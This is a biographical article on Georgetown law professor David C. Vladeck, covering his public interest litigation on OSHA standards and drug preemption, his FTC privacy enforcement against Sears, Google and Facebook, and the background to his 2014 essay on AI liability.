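# David C. Vladeck: his legal career and how he came to write on AI liability

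## Education, posts and the law behind his work

David C. Vladeck is an American lawyer who teaches at Georgetown Law. He spent the first half of his career suing on behalf of consumers, workers and people seeking government records, then ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). He comes up in discussions of liability for artificial intelligence because of one essay, "Machines Without Principals: Liability Rules and Artificial Intelligence", published in the Washington Law Review in 2014. In it he considers who should pay when an autonomous machine causes harm that nobody can trace to a human.

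Of the 28 law review articles in Vladeck's 2023 curriculum vitae, which Georgetown Law hosts, the essay is the only one with artificial intelligence in its title. Most of the others concern federal agencies, commercial speech or preemption, the rule that federal law can displace state law, including state tort claims, in which an injured person seeks compensation from whoever is legally responsible. The curriculum vitae gives the essay's journal as "Wash. Univ. L. Rev.", which suggests a different law review in St. Louis; the essay is in volume 89 of the Seattle journal. Vladeck has remained involved in the subject. As of October 2026, his Georgetown Law faculty page lists an August 2025 Brookings Institution piece that features him and discusses the standard of liability for self-driving cars.

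### Education and the Public Citizen years

Vladeck earned a B.A. from New York University in 1972, a J.D. (the standard American law degree) from Columbia in 1976 and an LL.M. (a master's degree in law) from Georgetown in June 1977. While working toward the LL.M., he was a fellow at Georgetown's Institute for Public Interest Representation, a clinic where law students work on real cases under experienced lawyers. He handled civil rights and administrative law cases there. Administrative law, the rules on what government agencies may and must do, remained part of his work in every later post.

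In September 1977 Vladeck joined Public Citizen Litigation Group as a staff attorney. The group is a small public interest law firm that serves as the litigation arm of the advocacy organization Public Citizen. It brings cases mainly in federal court, on matters such as health and safety regulation, open government and free speech. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader founded it with the lawyer Alan Morrison, according to *FTC Consumer Protection Chief*, a notice from the law firm Olshan about Vladeck's later appointment. Vladeck was the group's director from December 1992 to February 2003, supervising 11 lawyers and serving as general counsel to Public Citizen as a whole.

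Biographies differ on how long Vladeck worked at the group. The FTC's announcement of his appointment, quoted by Karst (2009) in *David C. Vladeck to Head the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection*, put it at "almost 30 years". A notice from the law firm Olshan rounded this up, calling him a "thirty-year veteran", and *Vladeck's Legacy at the FTC*, a note from the law firm Hunton at the end of his term, gives "nearly 30 years". Both firms were probably repeating the FTC. Georgetown's figure of "over 25 years" fits the dates better, since September 1977 to February 2003 is about 25 and a half years, and adding the fellowship year would still leave the total short of 27.

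According to the 2009 announcement, he had also argued more than 60 times before federal appeals courts and the states' highest courts. Georgetown's faculty page still gives the figure as "more than sixty" in 2026, so he seems to have done most of his appellate work before joining the FTC, although he has continued to take cases since.

### Georgetown, the FTC and Georgetown again

Vladeck had taught at Georgetown for 18 years before he joined its full-time faculty in July 2002. He was an adjunct professor from 1984, giving seminars on First Amendment litigation, advocacy and public interest law, and a visiting professor from January 1999 to June 2000. The current faculty page dates the visiting post to 2020, which is almost certainly a misprint for 2000. He was already a permanent member of the faculty by 2020. The page also says he taught civil procedure and a First Amendment seminar as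 a visitor, and both versions of his curriculum vitae list those subjects under 1999–2000.

Vladeck remained director at Public Citizen for some seven months after his Georgetown appointment began in 2002, and the new job also included litigation. From 2002 to 2009 he directed the civil rights section of the Institute for Public Representation, apparently the clinic where he had spent his fellowship year, under a shorter name. Its students worked on complex trials and appeals in civil rights and other public interest cases, according to *David Vladeck*, a biography from the National Consumer Law Center, on whose board he sits. An earlier version of his curriculum vitae, also from Georgetown Law, adds open government and health and safety cases to the clinic's docket, so he continued much of the kind of work he had done at Public Citizen.

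Vladeck has mainly taught civil procedure and federal courts. Civil procedure covers how a lawsuit runs, including whom a plaintiff can sue and where, and what evidence each side has to hand over. The federal courts course covers which disputes those courts may hear. His faculty page and two curricula vitae don't list a course on torts, the field of the 2014 essay, but the faculty page links to a 2024 ranking of law schools for tort law that features him.

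On April 14, 2009, the FTC's chairman, Jon Leibowitz, appointed Vladeck director of the Bureau of Consumer Protection, and he took leave from Georgetown. The bureau investigates and sues companies over unfair or deceptive practices, writes rules for businesses and collects consumers' complaints. Its staff was not large for that work. Gelles (2012), in *Consumer chief leaves FTC a feistier place*, put it at about 425, and the two versions of Vladeck's curriculum vitae give 435 and 450, counting investigators, paralegals and support staff as well as lawyers.

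Sources give different end dates for his term as bureau director. The FTC announced on December 17, 2012 that he would leave on December 31, and Hunton reported the same date. Harvard Law Review's author biography, *David C. Vladeck*, and Georgetown's faculty page give 2013, and the earlier curriculum vitae gives January 2013. The FTC's own date is preferable. The later dates can be explained by his part-time work as an adviser to the FTC's chairman from January to December 2013, when he no longer directed the bureau. Gelles had reported before the departure that Vladeck hoped to go on helping. The 2014 essay appeared the year after this advisory work ended, so he had only recently left government when it was published.

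Back at Georgetown, Vladeck returned to the Institute for Public Representation as a co-director, according to *David Vladeck*, a biography published soon after his return by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group. In 2014 Georgetown opened its Center on Privacy & Technology, a think tank on privacy and surveillance law that also trains students, according to the center's *About Us* page. The faculty page names Vladeck and Alvaro Bedoya as founders and describes the center as a continuation of the privacy work Vladeck had led at the FTC.

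Accounts of the center's founding differ in emphasis. Silicon Flatirons' *Alvaro Bedoya*, a speaker's biography, credits Bedoya alone with establishing it. He was its first executive director and had previously been chief counsel to the Senate Judiciary Committee's privacy subcommittee. IAPP's *Georgetown aims to produce leaders in privacy with new center*, a news item from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, lists Vladeck as one of four faculty directors at the launch, alongside Julie Cohen, Laura Donohue and Angela Campbell. "Co-founder", the word in the curriculum vitae, fits these accounts reasonably well, since Bedoya ran the center from day to day and Vladeck brought several years of experience enforcing privacy law.

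Vladeck also taught a practicum on privacy and technology jointly with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In the same year as the essay, he joined the National Academy of Sciences' Committee on Science, Technology, and Law, where he served until 2020. These roles put him in regular contact with technical people at about the time he was writing on autonomous machines, though neither is evidence of expertise in machine learning.

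His chair is named for A.B. Chettle, Jr. The 2023 curriculum vitae gives his title as A.B. Chettle, Jr., Professor of Law, while the O'Neill Institute, Georgetown's health law center, and Lawfare's contributor page, *David Vladeck*, describe it as a chair in civil procedure. The October 2026 faculty page lists him only as "Professor". According to that page, he teaches civil procedure, federal courts and an advanced seminar in administrative law, and is still faculty director of the privacy center. Undated biographies from the O'Neill Institute and NCLC also list him as director of a Civil Litigation Clinic, in which students handle trial court cases. He has probably given up the clinic, since neither the faculty page nor the 2023 curriculum vitae mentions it.

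### Who pays when the brakes fail

The 2014 essay rests on a few ideas from tort law that an ordinary accident can explain. A car's brakes fail at a crossing and the car hits a pedestrian, who breaks a leg and loses three months' wages. She could sue the driver, the garage that last serviced the car, the manufacturer, or the driver's employer. What she has to prove depends on whom she sues and under which rule.

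Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care. The pedestrian must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that the defendant was less careful than a reasonable person or company would have been, that this lapse caused the accident, and that she suffered a real loss. She might prove that the driver's brake warning light had been on for two weeks, or that a mechanic at the garage left a brake line loose. A case against the manufacturer is harder to prove, because she has to find out what happened in a factory or design office, perhaps years earlier, and persuade a court that a careful company would have acted differently. If the brakes failed even though everyone involved took reasonable care, she gets nothing under this rule and is left with her medical bills.

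Under strict liability, the pedestrian can win her case against the manufacturer without showing that it was careless. She must prove that the brakes were defective when the car left the manufacturer's hands and that the defect caused her injury. Even the best quality control in the industry is no defense if a bad brake line got through. The American Law Institute set out this rule for sellers of defective products in its 1965 restatement of tort law, and most states adopted some version of it. The institute is a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, and it elected Vladeck a member in 2008.

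She still has to prove that the product was defective. If the brakes failed because the owner drove on worn pads for years, there was no defect, and the manufacturer owes nothing. If the wreck burned and nobody can say why the brakes failed, her claim is also weak, although courts sometimes let a jury infer a defect when a nearly new product fails in a way such products ordinarily don't.

Products liability is the part of tort law that covers harm from defects in a product's design, manufacture, or instructions and warnings. A cracked brake line in a single car is a manufacturing defect. If every car of that model has a brake line that overheats because it runs too close to the exhaust, the defect is in the design. A manual that omits the need to replace the brake fluid may amount to a failure to warn. Products liability overlaps with strict liability, but someone injured by a product can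 also sue in negligence, and strict liability also applies to activities such as blasting with explosives. How strict products liability is depends on the type of defect. For a manufacturing defect like the cracked line, it doesn't matter how careful the manufacturer was. For design defects, courts in many states require evidence that a reasonable alternative would have avoided the harm, and for warnings they consider whether a reasonable one was missing. Both tests are close to judging whether the company was careful.

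The claim against the employer rests on the law of principal and agent. A principal is the person or company on whose behalf an agent acts, and may be liable for what the agent does. If the driver was delivering prescriptions for a pharmacy and ignored the warning light, the pharmacy must pay for the driver's negligence, even if it hired and trained the driver with care. The driver must have committed a tort while acting within the scope of the job, which would not include a weekend trip to the beach. If the driver did everything a careful driver would do, the pedestrian would have to show that the pharmacy was itself at fault, for example because it skipped the car's brake inspections. A company is usually not liable in this way for an independent contractor, someone who does the work without the company controlling how.

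The title of Vladeck's 2014 essay uses "principals" in this sense, and the essay focuses on machines that have no such person or company behind their decisions.

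## What the court record shows: Public Citizen Litigation Group

Vladeck became director of Public Citizen Litigation Group after about 15 years there as a staff attorney, and he continued to argue cases while running it. According to his Georgetown Law CV, the group's work covered administrative law, open government, class actions, preemption, free speech and the separation of powers (the limits on what Congress, the president and the courts may each do).

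As director he also testified in Congress, including four times in February and March 1995 at hearings on bills to change how federal agencies regulate. A profile from the Center for Progressive Reform, a think tank where he was a member scholar, describes him as one of the few people in those debates who defended a stronger role for regulatory agencies. It also credits him with more than 50 arguments in federal appeals courts, which fits the FTC's broader count of more than 60.

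### Supreme Court arguments

Public Citizen lists 67 cases that its lawyers have argued in the Supreme Court. It lists three under Vladeck's name, and his side won all three.

Less than five years after finishing law school, Vladeck represented truck drivers in *Barrentine v. Arkansas-Best Freight System* (1981). The drivers had lost a pay dispute in arbitration under their union contract, then sued their employer under the Fair Labor Standards Act, the federal law on minimum wages and overtime. The Court held that the arbitration loss did not bar the lawsuit.

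In *Edenfield v. Fane* (1993), Vladeck represented an accountant who wanted to approach potential clients in person, which Florida prohibited accountants from doing. The Court found that the ban violated the First Amendment.

*Richardson v. McKnight* (1997) was about prison guards who worked for a private company. Government officials can often escape damages claims through qualified immunity, which protects them unless they violated a clearly established right. Vladeck represented a prisoner who argued that the company's guards could not use this defense, and the Court agreed.

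Four years later, he was co-counsel on the losing side of a related case, *Correctional Service Corp. v. Malesko* (2001). A federal prisoner tried to bring a constitutional damages claim against the prison company itself, and the Court refused to allow it. Of his Supreme Court cases, these two probably come closest to the subject of the 2014 essay, since both concerned who must pay for harm inside a privately run prison. But they were civil rights cases, and neither involved a defective product.

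Vladeck's curriculum vitae also lists a fourth Supreme Court argument, which he made after leaving the group. In *Arlington Central School District v. Murphy* (2006), he represented parents who had won a special education dispute and wanted the school district to pay for their expert, and they lost. He was also co-counsel in 12 other Supreme Court cases listed there, and his side won about four of them. His three wins in three arguments for Public Citizen are therefore not typical of his results at the Court.

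### Ethylene oxide

Much of Vladeck's appellate work was against the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets limits on dangerous substances in workplaces. One dispute, over ethylene oxide, lasted almost seven years. Hospitals use this gas to sterilize instruments, and a federal research institute estimated that 75,000 health care workers were regularly exposed to it.

Vladeck is the first lawyer named for the plaintiffs in *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. Auchter*, a 1983 case in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. Two later opinions from the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, list him the way opinions usually list the lawyer who argued the case.

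In 1981 OSHA's limit was 50 parts per million (ppm), averaged over an eight-hour day. The agency had adopted it ten years earlier, before researchers knew that the gas could cause cancer. That August, Public Citizen's Health Research Group petitioned for an emergency limit of 1 ppm. The law allows emergency standards, which take effect without the usual public comment, when workers face "grave danger". OSHA refused. It conceded that 50 ppm might not protect workers well enough and promised an ordinary rulemaking, but by early 1983 it had published only a request for information. It expected to finish the rule in the fall of 1984.

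Public Citizen and several unions asked the district court to order the emergency standard, and in January 1983 the court gave OSHA 20 days to issue one. OSHA appealed. The D.C. Circuit called it a close question but reversed the part of the order requiring an emergency standard, in *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. Auchter* (1983). OSHA had estimated that hospital workers' exposure averaged about 10 ppm, and little data showed how many workers were exposed to more. The judges would not replace the agency's reading of such thin evidence with their own.

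The judges denied Vladeck's clients the emergency standard they had sued for, but found that OSHA had delayed unreasonably, which federal law allows courts to remedy. They ordered the agency to propose a rule within 30 days and said they expected a final one within a year.

OSHA proposed a rule on time, in April 1983, but missed the one-year mark. After more pressure from Public Citizen, it agreed to finish by June 15, 1984. McGowan (1986) describes the last days in *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. Tyson*, the D.C. Circuit's next opinion in the dispute. On June 14 OSHA had a final rule ready, with a daily average limit of 1 ppm and a separate limit of 10 ppm over any 15 minutes. It sent the rule to the White House budget office, which objected to both limits. OSHA's *Occupational Exposure to Ethylene Oxide; Final Standard* (1984), published eight days later, kept the 1 ppm limit but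 dropped the short-term limit.

Both sides went back to court. An association of companies that used the gas challenged the 1 ppm limit, and Vladeck argued that OSHA had no good reason to drop the short-term limit. The court upheld the 1 ppm limit. OSHA had estimated that exposure at the old limit would cause between 634 and 1,093 extra deaths per 10,000 workers, compared with 12 to 23 at the new one.

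The court sided with Public Citizen on the short-term limit. OSHA had assumed that any employer who met the daily average would also have to control brief bursts of gas. A hospital workers' union had shown that this need not be true, because someone who breathes 96 ppm for five minutes and none for the rest of an eight-hour shift has an average exposure of 1 ppm. McGowan sent the issue back to the agency and left open whether the budget office's involvement had been lawful.

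OSHA was slow again, and in 1987 the same court warned that any delay beyond the agency's proposed schedule would be unreasonable. OSHA's *Ethylene Oxide* (1988) set a limit of 5 ppm over 15 minutes, half the level in the 1984 draft.

The standard seems to have worked. OSHA's *Regulatory Review of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Ethylene Oxide Standard* (2005) found that exposures had fallen markedly and that newer sterilizers met the standard at about half the cost of older equipment with added controls. OSHA was reviewing its own rule, but it also asked for public comments, and none called for repeal.

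In July 2025 OSHA proposed looser respirator rules for ethylene oxide, citing the 1986 decision to argue that it need not make a new finding of significant risk. Johnson replies in *Public Citizen Testimony Before OSHA Regarding Ethylene Oxide* that the decision does not let the agency remove protections without evidence that workers will remain safe.

### Chromium and other safety cases

The suits over hexavalent chromium, a compound used in chrome plating and stainless steel welding, show how patient judges can be with an agency. OSHA accepted in the early 1990s that its exposure limit left workers at risk of lung cancer. Later, a study it commissioned estimated that a working lifetime of exposure at that limit would cause between 88 and 342 extra cancer deaths per 1,000 workers. When Public Citizen sued over the delay, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia rejected the suit in 1998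 because the science was still in dispute and OSHA said it would propose a rule by September 1999.

OSHA missed that date too. By the time of the second suit it had missed all ten of its own deadlines, and its lawyer admitted in court that a rule might take another ten or twenty years. In *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. Chao*, Becker (2002) wrote that no court in a reported case had reviewed a delay that long without ordering the agency to act. OSHA announced a rulemaking while the judges were finishing their opinion. The court sent the two sides to mediation for 60 days to agree on a timetable, and said it would impose one if that failed.

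Vladeck's part was smaller here. His colleague Scott Nelson argued the case, and the opinion lists Vladeck second. An earlier version of Vladeck's curriculum vitae describes him as "co-counsel", which the 2023 version changes to "co-lead counsel". The Center for Progressive Reform goes further and credits him with the legal strategy behind OSHA's rules on chromium, ethylene oxide and several other hazards. Court opinions don't establish who devised a strategy, but the Third Circuit's opinion in a third major OSHA case, *United Steelworkers of America v. Pendergrass* (1987), lists him as counsel for Public Citizen. That case concerned workers' right to know about hazardous chemicals.

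A few of his other cases concerned cars. He helped win a suit that forced the federal auto safety agency to implement a rule on tire pressure monitors, and he worked on an unsuccessful suit over weaker airbag tests. He also represented people who opposed a settlement that offered coupons to owners of General Motors pickup trucks with fire-prone fuel tanks. That case involved products liability, but the dispute was over the settlement's terms. The long selection of cases in his curriculum vitae includes no trial in which he represented an injured person against a manufacturer. His views on that kind of lawsuit are much easier to find in his writing on preemption.

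### Preemption and drug labels

Suppose a patient takes a prescription drug, suffers an injury the label didn't mention, and sues the manufacturer under state law for failure to warn. The company raises a preemption defense, arguing that a state jury cannot find the label inadequate because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved every word of it. Some federal statutes expressly bar states from adding their own requirements. Where a statute has no such provision, as with the one on drugs, a court can still find state law preempted if a company could not obey both sets of rules, or if the state rule would obstruct what Congress was trying to do.

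Vladeck wrote about this problem often before he went to the FTC. Between 2005 and 2009 he published six pieces with "preemption" or "preempt" in the title, and he testified on it in the Senate in 2007. The fullest statement is probably *A Critical Examination of the FDA's Efforts to Preempt Failure-to-Warn Claims* (Kessler and Vladeck, 2007), which he wrote with David Kessler, who ran the FDA from 1990 to 1997. The article, published in the Georgetown Law Journal in 2008, responded to a change at the agency. For decades the FDA had stayed out of failure-to-warn lawsuits. In 2002 it began asking courts to dismiss them, and in 2006 it set out its position in the introduction to a new labeling rule.

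Kessler and Vladeck start with how little is known about a drug when the FDA approves it. Companies usually test a drug on a few thousand people at most, rarely for more than a year or two. The trials will probably miss a serious reaction that affects one patient in 10,000, but if 200,000 people take the drug, about 20 will have that reaction. After approval, the FDA has to monitor some 11,000 drugs with weak tools. Doctors and patients report only a small fraction of bad reactions, and at the time the agency could not order label changes and had to negotiate them with the manufacturer. Lawsuits uncover information that the agency would otherwise lack, and Kessler and Vladeck write that these suits have often preceded FDA decisions to change a label or withdraw a drug.

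They also deny that the lawsuits interfere with the FDA's work. The agency's rules let a manufacturer strengthen a warning before seeking approval, and require a new warning as soon as there is reasonable evidence of a link to a serious hazard. A patient who wins gets money for her injury, not a court order to rewrite the label. If courts threw out these claims, companies would have less reason to keep labels current, and injured patients could be left without compensation.

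The FDA argued that a label has to balance a drug's risks and benefits, because a warning that exaggerates a risk can scare patients away from a drug that would help them. The agency has the staff and data to weigh both, while a jury sees one badly injured person and none of the patients the drug has helped. Juries in different states can also disagree about the same label, whereas with a single federal decision a company knows in advance what it must print. In the worst case, a company might have to pay damages for leaving out a warning that the FDA had considered and rejected.

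Kessler and Vladeck accept that the FDA should have final authority over labels, that a state could not pass a law requiring warnings the agency had not approved, and that courts should not second-guess a label as it stood on the day of approval. They disagree with the agency about what happens when new risks appear later.

They say that damages awards don't force companies to change labels, but also that the threat of awards gives companies a reason to change them. This weakens their position, because if the second claim is right, juries do influence labels, and a company worried about lawsuits may warn too much. They answer that the FDA reviews every change and can reject a bad one. That deals with the conflict over who decides what a label says, but it doesn't make verdicts more predictable for a company.

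The Supreme Court took up the issue in *Wyeth v. Levine*. Diana Levine, a musician from Vermont, lost part of her arm to gangrene after an injection of Wyeth's anti-nausea drug Phenergan. A jury found the drug's warnings inadequate, and Wyeth argued that the FDA's approval of the label preempted her claim. Vladeck and Sabbeth (2008) supported Levine in *Brief of Amici Curiae Former FDA Commissioners*, on behalf of Kessler and another former commissioner, Donald Kennedy. They argued, as the article had, that the lawsuits did not conflict with the FDA's authority and that the agency could not protect the public alone.

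In March 2009 the Court ruled six to three for Levine. It held that Wyeth could have strengthened its warning without waiting for the FDA, and that a manufacturer is responsible for its label as long as the drug is on the market. A company could rely on preemption only if it had clear evidence that the FDA would have rejected the warning. The Court also declined to defer to the agency's 2006 statement. Vladeck's side therefore won on the main point for brand-name drugs.

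In 2011 the Court ruled the other way on generic drugs, whose makers must copy the brand-name label and can't change it on their own. It had already ruled against Vladeck's view on medical devices in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008). He had argued in 2005 that the preemption clause in the device statute did not cover damages suits, but the Court applied it to suits over devices that had passed the FDA's full approval process.

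Brand-name manufacturers also kept a preemption defense. Kendall, Welsh and Devastey (2022) explain in *FDA Preemption and Albrecht's Progeny* that *Merck v. Albrecht* (2019) confirmed that judges, not juries, decide whether federal law preempts a claim. Goldberg and Gramling (2023), who favor preemption, read the decision as barring a claim when the FDA was fully informed of the reasons for a warning and said it would not approve the warning. They also read it as barring claims that rest on no new evidence of a link between drug and injury, which is close to what Kessler and Vladeck had conceded about the day of approval.

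### Clients' arguments and his own

Court records are good evidence of whom Vladeck represented, what he argued and whether he won, but weaker evidence of what he believed, because a lawyer's job is to make the client's best case. Before *Edenfield*, he had sued to make the FTC regulate the promotion of smokeless tobacco, and in 1998 he co-wrote an article predicting that the Supreme Court would uphold strict controls on tobacco advertising. Someone who knew only *Edenfield* might wrongly think he opposed limits on advertising.

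His choice of cases is some evidence of his own views, since a public interest firm can pick its clients more freely than most firms, and he ran this one for ten years. The preemption articles are better evidence because he wrote them under his own name. He was not a neutral observer in those either, as a note in the article with Kessler discloses that he had argued in court for preserving state damages claims while at Public Citizen.

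## What the agency record shows: the FTC, 2009 to 2012

Before he joined the Federal Trade Commission, Vladeck knew it mainly as an opponent. In June 2009, on his fourth day as bureau director, he told a conference at Georgetown that he had sued the commission a couple of times while at Public Citizen, and won. According to notes on the speech by his Georgetown colleague Tushnet (2009), he said the commission had wanted an experienced litigator with fresh eyes who was willing to try test cases.

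The bureau's staff investigates a company, drafts a complaint and often negotiates a settlement, and the commissioners then vote on it. The bureau director influences which companies the staff pursues and what it recommends, but doesn't decide cases. Some of the best-known actions of Vladeck's term also began before he arrived. His speeches, which carry a note that the views are his own, are therefore better evidence of what he thought than the FTC's orders are.

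### Unfair or deceptive practices

The FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably on a point that matters to their decision. According to a legal outline from the advertisers' association ANA (2025), the FTC does not have to prove that anyone was injured.

Unfairness is harder to prove. The commission must show that the practice causes substantial harm, that consumers could not reasonably have avoided the harm, and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh it. The commission's policy statement treats financial, health and safety harms as substantial but generally leaves out emotional ones, according to a 2012 speech from the FTC.

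The agency usually can't fine a company for a first offense under either heading. It can seek penalties from a company that breaks an earlier order, which is why so much of its privacy work ends in consent orders. These are binding settlements in which a company accepts duties set by the agency, usually without admitting wrongdoing. In his June speech, Vladeck asked for the power to seek civil penalties for first offenses, along with faster rulemaking and more freedom to litigate.

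### Two approaches to privacy

In the mid-1990s the FTC began with notice and choice, in which a website tells visitors what it collects and they decide whether to accept. In the early 2000s the agency moved to what it called a harm-based approach, concentrating on practices that did tangible damage, such as identity theft or a wrongful denial of credit. Vladeck (2009) explained in *The Role of the FTC in Consumer Privacy Protection* that this approach covered physical harm and intrusions such as spam and telemarketing calls, as well as financial harm.

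Vladeck objected to both approaches in an August 2009 interview with the New York Times. He doubted that most consumers read license agreements, or understood them if they did, according to ABA Journal's *Online Fine Print Doesn't Satisfy the FTC’s New Consumer Chief*. He also wanted the agency to consider whether tracking violated people's dignity, even if it cost them nothing.

Vladeck developed the second point in speeches that autumn. In *Promoting Consumer Privacy*, Vladeck (2009) described a teenager who does not want to say publicly that he is gay. A generation earlier, he could have looked up the subject in a library encyclopedia and left no trace. Online, his searches might bring him related advertisements, and companies he had never heard of might learn what he had looked for. The teenager would lose no money, but Vladeck counted damage to reputation and the fear of being watched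 as real harms. He did not want to ban targeted advertising, because it pays for much of what people read for free.

In both speeches he also asked, in passing, who is responsible for protecting data when "invisible service providers" store and process it remotely. He did not answer the question, which resembles the one in the 2014 essay.

The usual objection to a dignity standard is that it gives companies little idea of what they may do. In IAPP's *Departing FTC leaders reflect on tenure, share visions* (2012), the lawyer Bob Belair said that J. Thomas Rosch, a Republican commissioner, wanted the FTC to use its unfairness power only against tangible and substantial harm. Belair recalled that Congress had cut off the FTC's money in 1980 after the agency used that power against children's advertising. Vladeck thought the commission had to use unfairness to make progress on privacy. The commission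 used it in September 2012 against DesignerWare, whose software let rent-to-own stores secretly photograph customers at home through the webcams of rented computers.

To replace the two approaches, Vladeck proposed that companies build privacy into their products from the start, write better notices, and ask consumers only about uses of data they wouldn't expect, according to Hunton's *FTC Consumer Protection Head Shares New Vision for Consumer Privacy*. His proposal kept much of notice and choice. Three former FTC officials, Khan, Levine and Nguyen, were still arguing against notice and choice in 2025. In *After Notice and Choice*, they blame it for leaving the public exposed to surveillance and want the agency to use unfairness instead.

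### Sears

The case Vladeck cited most often that year concerned a Sears subsidiary that ran marketing for Sears and Kmart. Between April 2007 and January 2008, 15 percent of visitors to the two stores' websites saw a pop-up inviting them to join an online community. Those who left an email address received an emailed offer of $10 for joining and keeping research software on their computer for at least a month. The email said the software would "confidentially track your online browsing".

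The FTC's *Complaint* (2009) describes the registration page that came next. It had a license agreement in a scroll box that showed ten lines at a time, and the explanation of what the software did began at about the 75th line. To continue, people had to check a box stating that they had read and accepted the agreement.

Once installed, the software ran constantly and displayed no icon. It sent Sears's servers a record of nearly everything the user did online, including the text of secure pages such as bank statements, prescription records and library borrowing histories. It could also collect the sender, recipient and subject of web-based email.

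Sears had disclosed all this, and the FTC accepted that the software worked substantially as the agreement described. Courts had been enforcing online agreements against consumers for years. But the FTC alleged that the words "online browsing" gave people a much narrower idea of the tracking, and that a description so far down a license agreement did not correct that impression. It alleged that the failure to disclose the full facts adequately was deceptive because they would have mattered to someone deciding whether to install the software.

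"Under the harm framework, we couldn't have brought that case," Vladeck told the Times. Sears had paid its users, and the FTC did not allege that anyone had stolen their money or misused their records. To Vladeck, the injury was a stranger reading someone's financial records without a legitimate reason. His remark fairly describes the agency's priorities before him but overstates the legal obstacle. The FTC charged deception, which had never required proof of injury, so the harm framework was a policy about which cases to bring and did not limit the agency's power to bring this one.

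The Sears case predated Vladeck's time as director. Sears agreed to settle in June 2009, when he was only consulting for the agency, according to the ABA Journal. The commissioners approved the final order 4–0, according to an FTC release, and issued it on August 31, after he had become director. In his December speech, he said the disclosure was at the end of the agreement and listed passwords among the data collected. The complaint does not list passwords, and the agreement said that Sears tried to filter them out.

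The FTC's *Decision and Order* (2009) gave Sears three days to stop collecting data from the installed software and five to destroy the data it had already collected. For any future tracking software, Sears had to explain the data collection on a separate screen before the license agreement and get consent through a button that was not preselected. Sears admitted no violation. The order was to run for 20 years, until August 2029. According to the FTC's reply (2009), a lawyer at Sidley Austin complained that the separate screen was an attempt to set a new standard for disclosure. The order formally bound only Sears, but other companies' lawyers read such orders for signs of what the agency expects. After Sears petitioned in 2017, the commission modified the order in its *Order Reopening and Modifying Order*.

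### Google and Facebook

The orders against Google and Facebook belong more clearly to Vladeck's term. Google added a social network called Buzz to Gmail in February 2010. The FTC alleged that Google used people's email data for Buzz without getting the consent it had promised to seek in its privacy policy, and that it enrolled some users in parts of the service after they had declined it.

In October 2011 the commissioners finalized a 20-year order against Google. The order bars Google from misrepresenting its privacy practices and requires it to get users' express consent before sharing their information with third parties in ways that go beyond what it told users when it collected the data. Google must also run a comprehensive privacy program and have an outside assessor review it every two years. Vladeck later said that the Google and Facebook orders did not tell the companies "how to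 run their business" but required them to build privacy into it, according to IAPP's *Vladeck discusses FTC enforcement past and present*.

Within a year, Google was in trouble again, for tracking users of Apple's Safari browser with advertising cookies after telling them it would not. In August 2012 it agreed to pay $22.5 million for violating the order. This was the FTC's largest penalty for violating an order at the time, but it equaled only about four hours of Google's revenue. Jonathan Mayer, a graduate student at Stanford, had discovered the tracking; the FTC had not. According to eCampus News' *How a lone grad student scooped the government* (2012), the FTC's privacy division had a total staff of 50.

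The commission announced the Facebook settlement in November 2011 and made it final in August 2012. It had charged the company with eight counts, including one alleging that outside apps could reach users' data even when users had been led to think only their friends could see it. Facebook accepted duties much like Google's, also for 20 years, including getting express consent before it shared information beyond a user's privacy settings. It paid nothing but faced fines of $16,000 per violation per day if it broke the order, according to Hot Air's *How the government could fix Facebook* (2018).

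Rosch voted against the final order. Hoofnagle (2018) recounts in *Facebook in the Spotlight* that Rosch objected because Facebook had denied all the facts and because he wasn't sure the order covered what apps did with data. The majority replied that it clearly did. Later writers have tended to credit Vladeck with the order. Roberts (2018) writes in *Forcing Facebook to Behave* that Vladeck "imposed" it in 2009, but the date is wrong, and it was the commissioners who adopted the order after Vladeck's bureau negotiated it.

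### The Cambridge Analytica affair

Rosch's doubt about apps seemed more justified in 2018, when the public learned how the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained Facebook data through a personality quiz. The quiz app had at most 270,000 users but also collected data on 50 to 65 million of their friends, according to LexBlog's *FTC Issues Opinion and Order Against Cambridge Analytica for Deceiving Facebook Users* (2019).

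Vladeck responded to the Cambridge Analytica affair on April 4, 2018, in an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog titled "Facebook, Cambridge Analytica, and the Regulator's Dilemma: Clueless or Venal?" He called the affair the latest in a long line of privacy missteps by Facebook. He wrote that companies that break the rules either don't understand what they are doing or don't care. Hoofnagle read him as implying that Facebook was venal and noted that he proposed reforms to rein it in. *“Venality” Must Have Consequences*, from the advocacy group Open Markets Institute, treated the essay as a clear verdict that Facebook was venal and used it to call for heavy fines or a restructuring of the company.

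Hoofnagle thought Vladeck had misread Facebook. He saw Mark Zuckerberg as an ideologue who believed that the free flow of information mattered more than privacy. He thought a fine wouldn't change Zuckerberg's mind, and he wanted the FTC to hold executives personally liable. He also thought the 2012 order was hard to enforce. Its consent requirement had an exception for users who passed on information about other users, and until 2014 Facebook's default settings let people's apps collect their friends' data this way.

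The outside reviews were another weak point. Unlike auditors, who measure a company against fixed criteria, the assessors under these orders could accept standards the company had set for itself, according to IAPP's *Can FTC consent orders police privacy* (2018). Vladeck and Jessica Rich, his successor as director, defended the order vigorously. They were defending their own work, but Vladeck correctly predicted to Roberts in 2018 that the fine would be "in the ten figures". In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and create a privacy committee on its board. A federal judge approved the penalty in April 2020.

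Even TechFreedom's critical *Facebook Just Bought a $5 Billion Moat Around Its Business Model* acknowledges that the FTC could not have imposed that penalty without the 2012 order. The order therefore helped the FTC punish Facebook afterward, but it did much less to prevent the harm, since the company had been under it for years when the affair broke. In May 2023 the FTC alleged that Facebook had failed to comply fully with the 2020 order as well (Tsai, 2023, *FTC Says Facebook Violated 2020 Consent Decree*).

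### Bloggers and free products

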